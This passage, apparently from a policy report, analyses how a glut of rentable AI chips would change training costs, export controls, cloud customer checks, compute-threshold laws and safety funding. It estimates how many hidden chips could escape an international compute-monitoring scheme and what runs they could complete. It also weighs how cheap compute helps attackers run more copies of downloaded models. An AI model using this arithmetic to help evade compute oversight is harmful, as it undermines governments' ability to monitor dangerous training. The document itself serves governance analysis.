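The table adds two years of better algorithms at three different speeds. The middle speed is Epoch AI's estimate for 2012–2023, a halving of the compute needed every eight months. The fastest is the lower of the two rates MIRI found for matching an existing model. The slowest assumes algorithms improve as fast as chip price-performance, 49 percent a year.

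| Cost of the same ability | At $2.74 an hour | At $0.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Today | $19 million | $3.5 million |
| In two years, algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year | $8.7 million | $1.6 million |
| In two years, compute halves every eight months | $2.4 million | $0.4 million |
| In two years, algorithms improve 16-fold a year | $75,000 | $14,000 |

The fall in rent makes the run 5.5 times cheaper, about the same saving as 20 months of better algorithms at the middle speed. A group with $2 million would have to wait 26 months to afford this level of ability at October's rent, but only about six and a half months at fifty cents. At the fastest speed, the glut would shorten the wait by only about seven months. Rent can fall this far only once, but algorithms keep improving, so over a decade efficiency matters much more than a glut.

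Algorithmic progress may be slower for small groups. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that new algorithms help developers with large compute budgets far more than those with small budgets, whose gains from new algorithms are closer to the gains from better hardware. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which mixture-of-experts models are 1.1 times as efficient as ordinary ones at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25.

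MIRI's faster rate seems to conflict with this, but its data come from companies with experienced staff, and those behind the leaders can train on the output of stronger models. A newcomer without those advantages would probably progress more slowly.

#### What cheap chips don't include

The final training run is only part of the cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review, finds that research and development accounts for most of AI companies' spending on compute, because developers try many things that fail. If a newcomer used four chip-hours on experiments for each one in the final run, the cost would rise from $3.5 million to $17.5 million.

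Finishing the run in three months takes about 3,200 H100s with fast connections between them, and engineers who can keep them working together. Even Meta's engineers faced frequent interruptions when they trained Llama 3. A glut might make such engineers easier to hire, since failing AI companies lay people off. It might also make suitable clusters easier to find, as rents for small clusters were already falling in late 2026. Good training data are scarcer, and falling rents don't make them cheaper.

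Some dangerous models take little computing to train. AlphaFold, which predicted the shapes of proteins in 2020, took about 10^20 operations, according to Pilz and colleagues. On H100s that would be 70 chip-hours, or less than $200 even at October's rent. If specialized models like this could help someone make a pathogen, surplus compute would not add to the danger, because the obstacles have always been knowledge and data.

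#### Downloading instead of training

Open-weight models probably matter more to most would-be attackers than the price of renting compute. Someone who downloads a model pays nothing for its training and needs no research staff. Pilz and colleagues call the release of a model's parameters irreversible, because the developer can no longer withdraw the model or set rules for its use.

Chip prices still matter after someone has downloaded a model, because they determine how many copies that person can afford to run. A budget of $1 million rents 42 H100s for a year at $2.74 an hour each, or 228 at $0.50. At the lower price, an attacker whose AI agents search for flaws in software could make more than five times as many attempts. Defenders can buy the same number of extra copies, and the large companies among them can probably afford many more.

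The effect of a glut on the supply of open models is hard to predict. Companies that give models away need other funding, so a bust could mean fewer releases. But a struggling developer might also publish its best model to win users, or sell it to a buyer with weaker safeguards. Neither outcome has much evidence yet.

### Keeping track of chips

Governments try to limit the spread of advanced AI partly by controlling chips, which are easier to count than ideas. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that the United States hosted about three-quarters of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, and the European Union less than 5 percent. Google holds roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power. If a surplus appeared there, most of the idle chips would be under American law and held by a few rich companies.

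#### Used chips

Chips are harder to track once they are resold, and old ones are cheap. Eight V100s, the 2018 chips that Cao and colleagues bought used, are about as fast as one H100 on paper. At the cost per chip of their cluster, 8,000 V100s would match the raw speed of 1,000 H100s for about $1.4 million. The V100s would perform much worse in training because they have less memory and slower connections, and they would use over three times as much electricity. But their owner wouldn't have to deal with a cloud company.

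A bust could put newer chips up for resale. Hyperscalers would probably keep theirs, while lenders would seize and sell those of bankrupt neoclouds. A lender trying to recover its money has little reason to ask how a buyer will use the chips, unless the law requires it. However, a chip is worth much more in a working cluster than in a warehouse, so lenders might prefer to sell a whole site to another operator. If hyperscalers absorb the bankrupt neoclouds, fewer companies will own the chips, and regulators can monitor them more easily.

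#### Export controls and smuggling

In October 2022, the United States began requiring licenses to export chips such as the A100 and H100 to China, and in late 2026 it also began restricting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. MacCarthy and Klaus think Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12, 2026, may affect US policy on chip exports.

A glut would affect the profit from smuggling chips into China in two ways. Smugglers could buy chips more cheaply from sellers who needed the cash. But if better algorithms had caused the glut, Chinese developers would need fewer chips for the same work and would pay less for smuggled ones. The profit on each chip could therefore rise or fall. It would rise if export controls kept chips scarce in China while rental prices collapsed elsewhere.

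How much the extra chips would help a rival depends on what it lacks. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates how many past algorithmic improvements researchers could have developed under a cap on their computing. It concludes that caps alone would probably not slow progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states. Caps that might slow progress would have to be 10 to 100 times lower than the compute developers used to train leading models in 2025.

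That seems to contradict *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which warns that limits on compute could slow progress substantially, but both can be right because researchers may need few chips to invent a method and many to benefit from it. If so, surplus chips would help a country under export controls mainly by letting it use methods its researchers already know.

#### Checks by cloud companies

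Pilz and colleagues suggest that cloud companies should check who their customers are, as banks do, watch for suspicious activity, and be ready to shut down models that cause harm. They note that cloud companies have refused customers before. Amazon, for example, stopped hosting the social network Parler after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

A cloud company with a waiting list can turn away a doubtful customer without losing revenue, but one with idle chips and a loan payment due would lose the rent. A neocloud with 3,000 H100s and no tenant would earn about $3.3 million from the 10^25-operation run if it took three months at fifty cents per GPU-hour, so it would be tempted to check the customer less carefully. No study has measured whether cloud companies relax their checks when they have idle chips, but the incentive is clear enough that a legal duty to check customers would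 protect the public better than voluntary checks.

#### Hidden chips and international agreements

Some proposals would go further and have governments track nearly every chip. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a deal between the United States and China that would put auditors in both countries' data centers and chip factories, so each side could be confident that at least 98.5 percent of the other's chips were at monitored sites.

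In a country with the equivalent of a million H100s, the remaining 1.5 percent would be up to 15,000 chips. At 40 percent utilization, they could complete a training run of 10^25 operations in under three weeks, or one of 10^26 in six and a half months. As algorithms improved, hidden runs of the same size would produce more capable models.

Anthropic made this worry more concrete in December 2026. Kaplan wrote in an article that most of the company's leading models took no more than 10^26 operations, and many took considerably less, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). The anonymous author, posting on the forum LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another user replied that covert projects must be easier than the designers of Plan A had assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

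Vladimir Nesov, a third user, was less alarmed. The statement covers most of the models Anthropic released in 2026, so the biggest, Fable and Mythos, may have taken more computing to train. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods discovered since could reduce that to 10^26. If that is right, training a similar model would take 70 million H100-hours, which would cost $35 million at fifty cents an hour. These are an outsider's guesses, but they suggest that monitoring would have to cover clusters of a few thousand chips as well as the giant sites.

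### Laws that count operations

Several laws use training compute to decide which AI models need extra scrutiny. Developers can estimate it before training starts, and using it doesn't require agreement on what counts as a dangerous capability. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 in California and New York (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*).

| Law | Line, in training operations | Cost of reaching it at $2.74 an hour | At $0.50 an hour |
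|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | $19 million | $3.5 million |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | $192 million | $35 million |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | $192 million | $35 million |

California adopted its law in September 2025 and New York in December. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that an amendment signed in March 2026 brought New York's law into line with California's. The two still differ on fines, for example. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California's limit is $1 million each time, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. Illinois has since enacted a law too, and all three cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In November 2026, California set out its next steps toward mandatory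 safety standards, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the governor's office.

Better algorithms make a fixed compute threshold too lenient. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, then in about 27 months a developer will be able to use 10^25 operations to match a model trained with 10^26 today. The American state laws would not treat this equally capable model as a frontier model.

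Cheap chips would also make the EU's training-compute threshold too strict. If renting a chip cost fifty cents an hour, a university or small company could cross the threshold for $3.5 million, perhaps with a model years behind the best. In a glut caused by better algorithms, the law would both miss some capable models and burden developers of harmless ones.

At the end of 2026, American politicians were already arguing about a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 operations. The former White House adviser David Sacks objected that it would raise costs for smaller developers and give richer ones an edge. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his estimate that the threshold is about one-hundredth of the compute used for leading models. That implies leading models use about 10^27 operations, whereas Anthropic used at most 10^26 for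 most of its models. If Anthropic's figure is typical, a threshold of 10^26 would miss many models near the frontier, which strengthens the case for 10^25.

The state laws reduce the problem because their coverage also depends on the developer. A company counts as a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, even one model above the compute limit, so Anthropic probably remains covered if training Fable took more than 10^26 operations. Extra duties apply only to companies with large revenues, which in California means more than $500 million a year. That protects universities and start-ups, but some observers quoted by Brookings worry that companies will deliberately stay just below the limits. Efficient algorithms make it easier to stay below the compute limit without losing any capability.

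Lawmakers could lower the compute threshold every year as algorithms improve, but estimates of the pace vary so widely that any adjustment would be a guess. Lawmakers could instead test what a model can do. Kaplan's loss figures suggest a possible compromise, a threshold based on loss. Because loss measures a result of training rather than the compute used, efficiency gains would not weaken this threshold in the same way. It would still miss abilities that a model gains in later training.

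### What a bust would do to safety work

A surplus would probably come with financial trouble for the companies that make AI, which also do much of the research on making it safe. Safety teams earn little revenue directly, so a company that had to cut $1 billion in spending would find it easier to lose one of them than a group whose product customers pay for now. It might also release a model after fewer tests, to bring in revenue sooner. Both predictions are plausible but untested, because no leading AI developer has yet gone through a bust.

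The closest evidence on how surplus compute would affect safety research comes from a boom, when computing was scarce. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing it had secured to its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI never kept the promise and that the shortage of computing blocked the team's more ambitious ideas. Jan Leike, who had led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

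A surplus of chips would help safety teams mainly at rich companies, where the chips would otherwise be idle and safety researchers would no longer have to compete with products for them. OpenAI had plenty of computing by any university's standards, but its safety team went short because others in the company got theirs first. A company desperate for revenue would have even more reason to put products first.

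If more AI companies published how they divide their computing, outsiders could see whether they cut safety research during a bust. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for the company's own allocation, along with measures of how much of its research AI performs and how well people oversee its AI agents. Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from independent organizations work inside the company.

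#### A slower race

MacCarthy and Klaus expect a shortage of data centers to calm the race to train larger models, and they think AI developers would benefit. OpenAI and Anthropic each hope to gain a permanent lead through training, which MacCarthy and Klaus call "likely a fool's errand". If the race calmed, both companies could spend less on training and more on inference, which brings in their revenue.

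The argument is mainly about money, but a slower race would also give researchers more time to study each model before the next one arrives. MacCarthy and Klaus cite the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal technology" that businesses will take decades to absorb. They also cite a Bank of England report, which found that AI had so far added only about 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth since early 2024.

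In a glut, only a shortage of money would slow the race between AI developers. If chip rents fell by 80 percent, a developer that had spent $5 billion a year on them could do the same training for $1 billion. Investors would have to cut its budget by more than 80 percent before it trained less. A mild bust might therefore speed up training, but a severe one would slow it.

A severe bust would also leave fewer companies developing the most powerful models. Google, Microsoft and Meta earn most of their money from other businesses and could keep training large models on chips they already own. Regulators could watch three or four companies more easily than ten, which fits the advice of Pilz and colleagues to concentrate oversight on the largest users of compute. But those few companies would control the most powerful models, and governments might depend on them too much to regulate them strictly.

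MacCarthy and Klaus concede that concentrating on inference might not succeed. They note that the valuation Anthropic sought for its stock market listing fell from $2 trillion to between $1.3 and $1.5 trillion. If the new strategy failed, the pressure to release early would return.

#### Cheap chips for researchers and defenders

Independent researchers could gain the most from a glut. A university group with a $1 million grant could rent about 365,000 H100-hours at October's price, or two million at fifty cents an hour. It could then repeat experiments that only companies can now afford, such as training several copies of a medium-sized model to learn how bad behavior develops. California's law includes plans for CalCompute, a project to widen access to high-end computing, and the state could lease surplus chips for it at well below their former price.

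Surplus chips alone would not be enough for outside safety research, because many safety questions concern the most advanced models, which their developers keep private. Pilz and colleagues favor structured access, which lets approved researchers study a model closely without receiving a copy they could pass on. Without such access, outside researchers would have to work on open-weight models, which may not behave like the private ones.

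Surplus compute would also help defenders. The companies with the best models could use spare chips to search widely used software for flaws and fix them before others find them with weaker models. Pilz and colleagues add that even when everyone's models are about equally good, large companies can still run more copies. They doubt that these advantages would be enough in every field. In biology, for example, a very capable model may fail to find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model helped to design. Controls on laboratory equipment and checks on orders for synthetic DNA would help more there, and neither depends on the price of chips.

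Pilz and colleagues also warn that companies may not build defenses unless someone pays them. In a bust, a government could fund this work for less by renting idle chips and hiring laid-off engineers. It would have to act quickly, since failing owners sell their chips and engineers find other jobs within months.
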